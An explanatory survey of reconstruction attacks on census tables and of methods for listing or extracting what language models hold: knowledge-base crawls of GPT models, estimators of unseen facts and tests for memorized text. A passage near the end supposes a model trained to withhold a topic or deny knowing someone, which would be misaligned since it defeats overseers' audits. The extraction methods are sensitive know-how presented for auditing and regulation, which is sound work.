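Every statistic is a sum over records, so the tables form a large system of equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. Abowd and colleagues used commercial optimization software to find a list of records that satisfied the equations for each area. For example, the tables show 16 residents on one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, of whom 12 are Black, 4 are White and none are Hispanic. Another table lists the White residents by sex and age: a man of 67 to 69, a woman of 55 to 59 and two women of 70 to 74.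 A similar table covers the Black residents, and only one list of 16 records fits all the tables. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives on the block can find his race in that list.

Abowd and colleagues also measured how certain each reconstruction was. For every block, they used software to search for two lists that both fit the tables but differ as much as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, the reconstructed list must exactly match the swapped file, and an outsider can confirm this without seeing confidential data. With ages grouped into 38 bands, the difference was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. In an earlier run without two of the race tables, the blocks with zero difference were home to only 83 million people in total. An overseer of a language model has no equivalent check, because the method requires every answer to be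 exactly right.

Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstructed records with the real census responses and found that 46.6 percent matched on all five characteristics when age had to match exactly, and 91.9 percent when age was grouped into bands.

The reconstructed records have no names, so the attacker links them to a list of named people by block, sex and age, then assigns each person the race and ethnicity in the linked record. Abowd and colleagues first used marketing data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. They linked 166.1 million people and confirmed 68.5 million of those links, or 41 percent, against the census responses. The main weakness was the marketing data, since only 37 percent of its records matched the census on person, block, sex and age band. To simulate an attacker with accurate data, they repeated the test with block, sex and age taken from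 the census itself, and confirmed 208.5 million of 267.8 million links, or 78 percent.

### The objection that many lists fit

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a reconstruction proves little if many others fit the same tables. The example is a census tract (a group of blocks) in Laramie County, Wyoming, with 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tables for blocks give only the age band. The table for the whole tract gives exact ages: one man is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29. The number of ways to assign these ages to the 13 men is

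**13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880**

and all of them fit the tables. Muralidhar then made ten different reconstructions for all 338 men in that age band in the tract and linked each to an invented list of named people. Any two reconstructions gave the same name to the same record only 16 percent of the time on average, and no record got the same name in all ten. Domingo-Ferrer, who made the case jointly with Muralidhar in 2023, repeated in 2025 that a large number of databases can be compatible with the same statistics.

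Muralidhar is right about exact ages, and the Bureau's own match rate of 46.6 percent supports this. But in the Wyoming example, everything else about the 13 men is already determined. Muralidhar notes that listing a block's residents by sex, age band and race only requires copying out the tables. Abowd and colleagues reply that an attacker doesn't need exact ages. In their data, 44 percent of people are the only ones on their block of their sex and age, or age band, and an attacker can link each of them to one record whatever exact age the software assigned. Their search for the most different reconstructions also found that, with age in bands, no more than 20.1 percent of records nationwide could differ between any two.

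The objection is stronger against an overseer of a language model. The Bureau's researchers could calculate how many records were in doubt, but an overseer who finds one dataset that would explain a model's answers usually can't tell how many others would explain them just as well.

### The objection that guessing does as well

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticized the Bureau for never comparing its results with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks and drew random combinations of sex and exact age. In 52.6 percent of cases, somebody on the block had that combination. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent. The Bureau had reported 46.48 percent for its reconstruction at that time, so using billions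 of statistics apparently improved on chance by less than six percentage points.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) predicted people's race and ethnicity from the majority in their census block. Francis, who helped design Diffix, called this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Census Bureau publishes block statistics precisely so that people can draw such conclusions.

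Abowd and colleagues answer that Ruggles and Van Riper counted matches too generously. In the simulation, a guess succeeded if it fitted anyone on the block, so many guesses could match the same resident. The Bureau's method lets each real record match only once. Ruggles and Van Riper had also cited a Bureau experiment in which swapping half of all households barely changed the match rate, as expected if most matches were luck. Later results don't fit that explanation. When Abowd and colleagues raised the share of swapped households from 5 to 50 percent, matches on exact age fell from 46.8 to 32.7 percent, and matches on age bands fell from 91.1 to 62.6 percent.

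Their main reply is that an outsider's inference about a person is a breach only if it could not be made without that person's own record in the tables. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents said in 2020 that they were White. Anyone can guess with that confidence that a particular resident is White, and the guess would be just as good if she had never returned her form. Testing directly for breaches would mean removing each person in turn and repeating the whole attack, which is not feasible for 308 million people. Abowd and colleagues instead looked at a group for whom guessing works badly. Its members live on blocks with only one possible reconstruction, differ from the most common race and ethnicity there, and are the only people of their sex and age band on the block. The table shows how often each method gave linked people the right race and ethnicity.

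| Method | Everyone, marketing data | Everyone, accurate data | Hard-to-guess group, marketing data | Hard-to-guess group, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random answer in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics are right about the average over everyone. With accurate data the reconstruction beats the simplest guess by 1.3 points, and with marketing data it does worse. In the hard-to-guess group, however, the reconstruction is right 19 times out of 20. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong there, because the group consists of people who differ from it, so the fairer comparison is the random guess, which is right about one time in five. Both kinds of guess also use the block's published race totals, which gives them an advantage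 over guesses made without any census tables.

The 95 percent figure covers 3.4 million people, about 1 percent of the population, whom Abowd and colleagues identified using the confidential responses. A real attacker would have to select people by their reconstructed race, and might be right more or less often. The reconstruction also did well on a larger group, 23.8 million people who live on blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differ from their block's most common race and ethnicity. It was right about them more than half the time, at least 32.6 points better than the random guess.

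Both sides largely agree that the tables reveal people's records with ages grouped into bands. Ruggles and Van Riper write that anyone can easily rearrange the main table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. The two sides disagree about how much harm this does. Ruggles and Van Riper consider census data too harmless and too easy to find elsewhere for anyone to bother. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a 2023 history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's responses from the decennial census. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race only as an illustration, and that other tables could expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

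### The 2026 ban on noise

The Bureau used its experiment to justify a new system for the 2020 census that added noise under differential privacy. On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned such noise from all the Bureau's publications. Under the order, the Bureau must protect people mainly by "coarsening" (rounding numbers or merging categories) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Bureau officials conceded in August 2026 that the rule will make some data impossible to publish.

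Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues against the order with a made-up county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes only totals that combine businesses, but the totals overlap. Suppose the North Bend brewery and bottler together employ 30 people, the two bottlers employ 25, and the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 35. Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second leaves 40, which is twice the number of people at the North Bend brewery, so that brewery employs 20.

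### What counts as recovery

The census dispute depended on how much better a reconstruction is than a guess, which Dinur and Nissim's theorems don't measure. Suppose 500 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and every count may be off by up to 500. The first theorem guarantees that an overseer who asks for all possible counts gets at most 2,000 bits wrong. Marking everybody as healthy, without asking for any counts, gets only 500 wrong. A guarantee of 80 percent accuracy is useful when half the people have the disease, because guessing would be about 50 percent accurate, but not when one in twenty does and guessing is 95 percent accurate. An overseer should therefore credit a method only with what it recovers beyond the best guess available without the answers.

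This matters at least as much for language models, because they learn general patterns so well. In *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) class trained generative models as aggregate data, along with published statistics, and note that such data are not necessarily anonymous. A model that gives the right occupation for 80 percent of the people on a list may have inferred many of the answers from names and home towns. The ideal comparison is with a model trained in the same way but without those people's records. If training that second model is too expensive, an overseer can do as the Bureau's researchers did and separately score the people for whom the obvious guess is wrong.

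## Listing the facts held by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1

The researchers who attacked Diffix and the census tables knew from the start what a record looked like and which parts of it they were missing. An overseer of a language model usually doesn't know which people, companies or places the model has information about, so it doesn't know what to ask.

Asking the model for an overview doesn't help. In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows. It replied that it doesn't "know" any, then mentioned "millions to billions". They compared this answer with a list of facts that most of them had helped to extract from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The list had entries for 1,200,692 people. Tests with prepared questions are more reliable but cover only what the testers thought to ask.

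### From one name to millions

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, let the model's own answers supply the next questions. The method is called crawling, after the way search engines follow links from page to page. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in four steps:

1. **Ask about one name.** The model returns everything it can about the name as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize". The first name was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
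2. **Pick out new names.** A second prompt asks the model to separate named entities, such as people, organizations and works of art, from dates, web addresses and long phrases. The statements about Bush produce MIT, where he worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born. Without this filter, early attempts drifted off into translations and facts about words.
3. **Ask about each new name.** The crawl covers all the names one step from Bush, then all the names two steps away, and so on. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.
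4. **Merge duplicates.** The answers used 788,000 different relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". Software combined names with similar meanings, which left 567,000. It also reduced the types of entity, such as "film" or "company", from 103,000 to 4,715. Among the entities themselves, it merged only people, and only if they had the same birth date, similar names and 30 percent of their statements in common.

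The name a crawl starts from hardly affects the resulting list. In small crawls about ancient Babylon, *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) found that lists from ten different starting names resembled each other as closely as lists from repeated runs with a single name.

A crawl uses queries much less efficiently than the attacks on databases. Dinur and Nissim's overseer includes many people in each count and works out the individual records afterwards. Each query in a crawl covers only one entity, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of entities.

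### What the crawls produced

In the crawl of GPT-4o-mini, the model was asked about 5.8 million names and returned a non-empty answer for 2.9 million. This produced 101 million statements in 27 hours, for $3,500 including trial runs. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) then crawled GPT-4.1 and obtained 100 million statements from 6.1 million entities in 18 days, for $14,136. Both crawls were stopped after ten steps, with names still left to ask about.

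These totals depend partly on the prompt. In GPT-4o-mini's list, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 statements and 66,000 have exactly 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. Both numbers appear in the prompt, which probably explains why they are so common. The totals also depend partly on chance. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 statements and 32 had about 38.

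It is hard to estimate what share of the model's knowledge the list covers. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, but an outside estimate is 8 billion parameters, which would be 79 per statement in the list. Hu and colleagues derive a theoretical minimum of about 4 parameters per statement from Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity measurements. By these figures, the crawl extracted about a twentieth of the facts the model could hold. The true share of its knowledge could be much higher, because the minimum comes from artificial data and a model also uses its parameters for grammar, reasoning and much else.

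An overseer may recover a fact by asking about one of the people or things it connects, but not by asking about the other. GPT-4.1's list has 402,333 statements that one person is married to another, but only 16 percent also appear in reverse. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing reverse statements. It gave the right spouse 9 percent of the time, returned nothing 13 percent of the time, and otherwise gave a wrong name. An overseer who had asked only about the second person in these couples would usually have concluded that the model didn't know about the marriage.

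The list also contains clues about the training data. It records fewer than 20 people as having died in June 2024, and the numbers stay low for the rest of the year. This fits OpenAI's stated knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024 for GPT-4.1. Some entries contain image file names, which Ghosh and colleagues think the model memorized from a source such as Wikipedia or Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

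A data protection authority would be more interested in personal details. Ghosh and colleagues searched the entries about people and found two with phone numbers, one with an email address and none with a postal address. They conclude that the list has virtually no sensitive content, but add that this doesn't guarantee privacy. The lack of sensitive content in the list is weak evidence about what the model knows, because the crawl reaches people through links that begin with a famous engineer. It queries the model about a private individual only if the name turns up in a statement about someone else. It also requests "all facts" without specifically requesting a phone number.

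Counting what a model mentions can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues reject as false ChatGPT's prediction that it would know more men than women, because GPT-4.1's list has 1.16 women for every man. But only about 22 percent of the people in that list have a stated gender. In GPT-4o-mini's list, the stated gender is "female" almost twice as often as "male", yet 47 percent of the first names are male and 37 percent are female. The models may mention gender more often for women than for men.

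### How many of the statements are true

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 statements from GPT-4o-mini. For each one, they searched the web for the subject and object and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare the statement with the top five results. Llama rated 31 percent as true, 61 percent as plausible, 1 percent as implausible and 7 percent as false. "Plausible" means the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted the statement. A similar check of 1,000 statements from GPT-4.1 rated 75.5 percent as true, 5 percent as plausible and 19.5 percent as false. People who checked another 100 found 75 percent correct and 14 percent wrong.

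The two headline figures don't show how much more accurate GPT-4.1 is than GPT-4o-mini, because the two checks evidently treated doubtful cases differently. The "plausible" group shrank from 61 to 5 percent, so GPT-4.1 appears both more than twice as likely to state something true and almost three times as likely to state something false. The larger models probably are more accurate. When Hu and colleagues applied one check to samples of similar size from several models, it confirmed 38 percent of the statements from GPT-4o-mini and 78 percent of those from the larger GPT-4o.

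The measured accuracy of a crawl can depend heavily on how its statements are checked. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a crawl of GPT-5.1 with an improved method that gives every entity a number and a short description. When a name comes up, a model compares it with the most similar entries already in the list and decides whether it refers to a new entity. This keeps the city of Munich separate from the 2005 film *Munich*. An automatic check rated 92.8 percent of a sample of statements as true. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the figure drops to 80 percent if the checking model doesn't see the description of the subject, even though GPT-5.1's statements are unchanged.

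The table compares the three crawls, using the automatic checks.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
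| Merged duplicate entities | People only | No | Yes |

The entity counts aren't comparable either. GPT-4.1's list has at least seven entries for New York City, including "New York City, USA", "City of New York" and "N.Y.C." Ghosh and colleagues calculate from the aliases in the list that duplicates inflate the count by at least 2 percent. The real figure is probably much higher, since merging cut GPT-5.1's list by 31 percent, from 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Merging also accounts for much of GPT-5.1's query count. Most of that crawl's 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models sorted and matched names, whereas the 5.8 million queries reported for GPT-4o-mini include only the questions about entities.

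In all three crawls, a dollar bought between 5,000 and 10,000 statements that the check rated as true, but it is hard to tell which ones they are. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 statements from GPT-4.1's list that they could not confirm and sorted them by type of error. In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong, often because it belonged to something related. For example, one statement lists William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Another 9 had a subject that was invented, ambiguous or very obscure. The last 9 had an odd relation, probably because of the software that merged relation names rather than the model.

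Statements about obscure subjects are the hardest to verify. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, following the links in each article to find the next subjects. They compared claims from a sample of articles with Wikipedia, leaving out subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. One step from the start, 94 percent of the claims were true and 4 percent could not be verified, though these figures come from only ten articles. Six steps out, 56 percent were true and 43 percent could not be verified. The share of false claims never rose above 2 percent.

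Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the check can't verify what the model knows at greater depth, and that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods there. Their data would look the same if the model were making things up, because a source with little information on an obscure subject can neither confirm a real detail nor contradict an invented one. Public sources can't settle private facts about ordinary people, but a regulator who can search the training data could settle many of them.

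### Why some crawls never end

A crawl ends when it has no names left to ask about. The queue grows while each question adds more than one new name on average, and it eventually empties if the average drops below one and stays there. A crawl that brings out only stored knowledge must end, because a finite number of parameters can hold information about only a finite number of things, so eventually the answers contain only names already in the list.

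Invented names have no such limit. GPT-4o-mini's list includes fictional characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which seem to come from attaching made-up numbers to a real name. A model can continue a series like this forever without having stored anything about its members. By the compression measure that Morris and colleagues use, even a million such names would contain almost no information, because a very short program could print them all. But a crawl queries the model about each one, and the answers may contain more inventions.

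To test whether crawls end, Giordano and Razniewski limited them to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock market index. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, and all 30 runs ended within about three hours. The runs found an average of about 1,670 entities for Babylon, 274 for the index and 163 for the series. They then varied the language and the model for the Babylon topic and stopped any run still going after 96 hours.

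| Crawls about ancient Babylon | Runs that ended | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, English | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

A long list can be a sign that a model knows little about a topic and is padding the list. Llama 4 Scout does not know 260 times as much about Babylon as GPT-4.1-mini. Its entities included Wikidata-style identifiers such as "Q768509", many of them invented, and the central bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding syllables to a Babylonian name that ended in "mu-mu-mu", and each version counted as a new entity. In Italian, GPT-4.1-mini went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period" and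 then to ever longer variations.

A crawl can finish and still contain false statements. Giordano and Razniewski did not check the statements' accuracy, but they did check whether repeated runs agree. They divided the number of entity names that matched exactly between two runs by the number of distinct names across both. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the stock index. If the two lists are equally long, between half and two thirds of the names in each also appear in the other. The runs differed even though the researchers had turned off random sampling.

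Some of the disagreement is only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also counted names with nearly the same meaning, 58 to 69 percent had a match in the other run. But some facts appear in only some runs. Two of the ten runs produced the same seven statements about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, and the other eight produced none. Agreement was highest for well-known entities and lowest for those missing from Wikidata, so a single crawl is least dependable for obscure facts.

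Repeating the crawl makes the results more consistent. When the researchers kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs and compared them with entities selected the same way from three other runs, 75 percent had a match, up from 58 percent. This triples the number of queries and filters out only errors that vary between runs. In the GPT-4.1 project, Hu and colleagues found that a GPT model and a Llama model both gave a wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, so an error can persist even when the model changes.

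Different models also produce different subjects. Saeed and Razniewski started GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 from Vannevar Bush and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three lists, which is 17 percent of each list and 7.3 percent of the distinct subjects across the three lists. An overseer could ask one model about the names that another produced, which might reach subjects that the first model's own answers never lead to.

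Nobody has completed a crawl without a topic limit on either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1. Giordano and Razniewski note that such a crawl could run indefinitely if even one topic led the model to make things up. They suggest a stopping rule based on the topics they tested, which were exhausted within about 20 steps. Under this rule, a crawl has probably finished every topic it reached at least 20 steps before stopping. Both large crawls stopped after ten steps, so we can't infer from the rule that they finished any topic.

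The GPT-5.1 crawl doesn't seem to have been close to finishing either. After covering its first 500,000 entities, it had added 1.4 million new ones to the list, almost three for every entity covered. Hu and colleagues report an average of 38.4 statements per entity, and at that rate 38.4 million statements cover only 1 million entities. The other 600,000 or so in the list are probably names that came up in an answer but that the crawl never covered.

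*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) avoids the problem by giving up on a complete list. It uses a fixed set of 10,000 entities and prompts each model for every fact it holds about them. This process always ends and allows fair comparisons between models, but somebody again has to choose the entities in advance.

### Estimating what has not come out

An overseer who stops early can still estimate how many more facts the same questions would have produced. Ecologists similarly estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. The more of those species they have caught only once, the more they have probably missed.

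*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each item appears. Here n₁ is the number of items seen exactly once, n₂ is the number seen exactly twice, and so on. The number of further queries, as a multiple of those already made, is t, so t = 1 means doubling the total number of queries.

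The method assumes that each item turns up at random at its own steady rate. Suppose an item should appear λ times on average in the first round of queries. The chance that it is absent from the first round but appears in the next is

**e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ))**

The rate λ is unknown, but there is a way to avoid needing it. Writing the second factor as a power series turns the product into t times the chance of seeing the item exactly once in the first round, minus t² times the chance of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Adding this up over all items gives

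**expected new items = t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …**

Every quantity on the right is something the overseer has counted. The trouble is that the powers of t grow very fast. With t = 100, one extra item in n₂ would change the result by 10,000. The *smoothed Good-Turing estimator*, which Li and colleagues use, therefore keeps only the first k terms and shrinks each of them:

**expected new items = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ**

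**hₛ = −(−t)^s × P(at least s heads in k coin tosses)**

The coin in this formula lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1).

For example, suppose an overseer has seen 100 items once and 40 items twice, and wants to know what as many queries again would bring, using k = 2. Then t = 1 and the coin is fair. Two tosses give at least one head with probability 0.75 and two heads with probability 0.25, so h₁ is 0.75 and h₂ is −0.25. The estimate is

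**0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 40 = 75 − 10 = 65 new items**

The items seen twice lower the estimate because they show that the answers have begun to repeat themselves.

Li and colleagues used the method to estimate how many mathematical theorems each of nine models can name. They sent each model 30,000 queries, asking for up to 20 theorems in each. To remove invented theorems and combine different names for the same one, they looked up every answer on Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. ChatGPT-4o could have given up to 600,000 answers but named only 702 different theorems, because models often repeat the same ones, such as the Pythagorean theorem. Its estimated total was 1,189, so the queries had recovered about 59 percent. The older ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064.

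The researchers tested the estimator by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they reached at most three times as far as the visible data (t = 3). The figure of 1,189 uses t = 100, which means 3 million further queries that nobody has made.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates stop rising at around t = 80. The formula would level off in any case, so this does not show that the models have run out of theorems. With k = 8, the value that worked best for most models, the first two weights are 7.7 and −26.4 at t = 100, and they never go beyond 8 and −28, however large t becomes.

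Comparing models raises further doubts. The estimated total is 1,194 theorems for Mistral 7B, a small model, but only 201 for the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's estimate is probably low because it gives much the same list every time, not because it knows fewer theorems. Li and colleagues also found that clearer instructions and more random sampling increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, although neither changes what is in the model's parameters. The method seems to measure how varied a model's answers to a given prompt are, which is only loosely related to how much the model knows.

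Invented names can also inflate the estimate, because each is likely to appear only once and the estimate rises with the number of items seen once. Looking up every theorem avoids this. In the GPT-5.1 crawl, 885,218 entities, or 56 percent, appear only once. This could mean that much of the model's knowledge remains undiscovered, that many of the entities are invented, or both. The estimator can't be applied to a crawl anyway, because it requires asking the same question every time, and each question in a crawl depends on earlier answers.

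### Items that never appear

The formula treats the answers as independent draws in which each item's chance of appearing stays the same from one draw to the next. This is reasonable for separate conversations that start with the same prompt, provided the developer doesn't change the model between them. It is less accurate for the 20 theorems within one answer, since a model that has just listed a theorem is unlikely to list it again.

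A model that withholds a topic breaks the assumption much more seriously. Suppose the model in the worked example also has information about 500 theorems in topology, but training has made it omit topology whenever someone asks for a list. None of the 500 appears, so the overseer still counts 100 items seen once and 40 seen twice, and the estimate is still 65. The estimate would be the same for a model that had never encountered topology. If the overseer then asks about topology in a different way, the 500 theorems may appear. The earlier counts could not have predicted this, because a theorem's chance of appearing depends on the question.

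Facts a model knows can be missing from its samples even if nobody trained it to hide them. Gekhman and colleagues' probe picked out some right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, so no estimate based on those samples would have included them.

A crawl has the same limitation, because an empty answer doesn't show why the model gave it. GPT-4o-mini returned nothing for half of the 5.8 million names. It may have had no information, or it may have classified the name as something other than a named entity, and the prompt asks for an empty list in both cases. A model trained to deny knowing about someone could also return an empty list, and the crawl would move on to the next name.

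## Recovering memorized text by sampling and by reading probabilities

A publisher that suspects a model has memorized its novel already has the text, so it only needs to test whether the model can reproduce it, not list everything the model knows. For a single passage, we can calculate exactly how many queries this test takes.

In the usual test, the overseer splits a passage from the training data in two, sends the model the first part, typically 50 tokens, and checks whether the model continues with the second part word for word. Most researchers make one attempt per passage and use *greedy decoding*, in which the model picks its most probable token at every step.

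Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example of a passage this test misses. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model, with the start of a passage that had a 50-token ending. The correct token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions in the ending, but only the second most probable at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token, and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. Sampling each token from the 40 most probable instead gave a 16.2 percent chance of producing the entire ending in one attempt.

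### Repeated attempts

Call the chance of success in one attempt q. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. Therefore:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

To succeed with a chosen probability c, the overseer needs

**n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − q)**

With q at 16.2 percent, the ending first appears after about 6 attempts on average (1/0.162 ≈ 6.2). But an overseer who stops after 6 attempts has only a 65 percent chance of seeing it. For a 95 percent chance, the formula gives 17 attempts.

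If each attempt has a small probability q of producing the memorized text, an overseer needs about 3/q attempts to be 95 percent certain of seeing it at least once. After 100,000 failed attempts, the overseer can therefore be fairly sure that q is below 3 in 100,000, but not that it is zero.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 sampled answers for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched. They then applied it to 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3 percent of the endings. Sampling could eventually produce up to 9 percent, but it takes about 17 attempts per email to match greedy decoding, counting an ending as reproduced if it has at least an even chance of appearing.

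### One likelihood query instead of many attempts

An overseer who has the whole passage and can make likelihood queries can calculate q without sampling. The model processes the passage once and returns the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities for the ending gives q. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a 50-token ending in which every token has a probability of 90 percent. The whole ending has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, so sampling would take 194 attempts on average to produce it once.

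The table compares the two kinds of query.

| Probability of the ending (q) | Attempts on average | Attempts for 95% certainty | Time at 1,000 attempts a second | Likelihood queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 6 | 17 | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 0.3 seconds | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds | 1 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 10^-21 | 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 | 95 billion years | 1 |

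Likelihood queries require the overseer to supply the ending, a disadvantage that the table doesn't show. An overseer who has only the text before a phone number may get the number by sampling, but with likelihood queries they would have to test candidate numbers one at a time. Many commercial providers also return few probabilities or none.

To examine a whole book, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues test a passage starting at every tenth character, so that they don't miss memorized text because of where a passage begins. This takes about 27,000 likelihood queries for *The Great Gatsby*, whereas making 100,000 sampling attempts on each passage would take 2.7 billion. In one extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reproduced almost the whole first Harry Potter book from its first few words without any random sampling, so an overseer would need very few queries. But most of the 14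 models tested had not memorized most of the 200 books.

### How high a probability counts as memorization

A capable model can predict some text it has never seen, so a correct ending doesn't prove memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this with a deliberately flawed test. They told a chat version of the open model OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages from Wikipedia, so it only had to copy from the prompt. It repeated 70.1 percent of the passages from its training data exactly, and 70.6 percent of passages it had never seen. Without the second figure, the first might look like evidence of memorization.

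They therefore define memorized text by a *matched comparison*:

1. Collect passages from the training data, along with passages of the same kind and length that the model never saw.
2. Measure the probability of every ending in the same way.
3. Set a threshold that very few of the unseen passages exceed. With 5,000 unseen passages, the fifth-highest probability gives a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent.
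4. Count a passage as memorized only if its probability is above the threshold.

If a new passage is unseen, like the other 5,000, and of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001. The false positive rate is the chance that such a passage ranks in the top five, which is 5 in 5,001.

Comparing passages the model trained on with passages it never saw reveals many false positives when the endings are short. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the 10-token endings from its training data. The false positive rate, based on the unseen passages, was 1.84 percent, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions are false positives. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74 percent, and the false positive rate was at most 0.04 percent.

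Reading the probabilities reveals more memorization in long endings than in short ones, despite the low rate for long endings. To hold false positives at 0.1 percent, a 10-token ending needs a probability of at least 95 percent to count as memorized, because many short endings are easy to predict. A 50-token ending needs only about 9 in a million. After subtracting false positives, 2.64 percent of the long endings count as memorized, compared with 1.06 percent of the short ones. Sampling would need about 335,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of producing a long ending whose probability is right at the threshold.

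A larger query budget makes the problem with short matches worse. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a paper by Liu and colleagues that reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, but Liu and colleagues counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book. They also sampled 100 answers for every excerpt, which produces about 100 times as much text as the book. Some five-word phrases will match by chance, and the more answers are sampled, the more such matches there will be. Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

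Matched comparisons depend on how similar the two sets of passages are. Cooper and colleagues separated theirs by date, and newer articles may be harder to predict simply because they cover newer events. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested a classifier on WikiMIA, which also separates Wikipedia texts by date. Using only the words in the texts, and without querying the model, the classifier scored 0.97 at telling training texts from later ones, where 0.5 is chance. A regulator could avoid this problem if the developer had set aside random passages before training.

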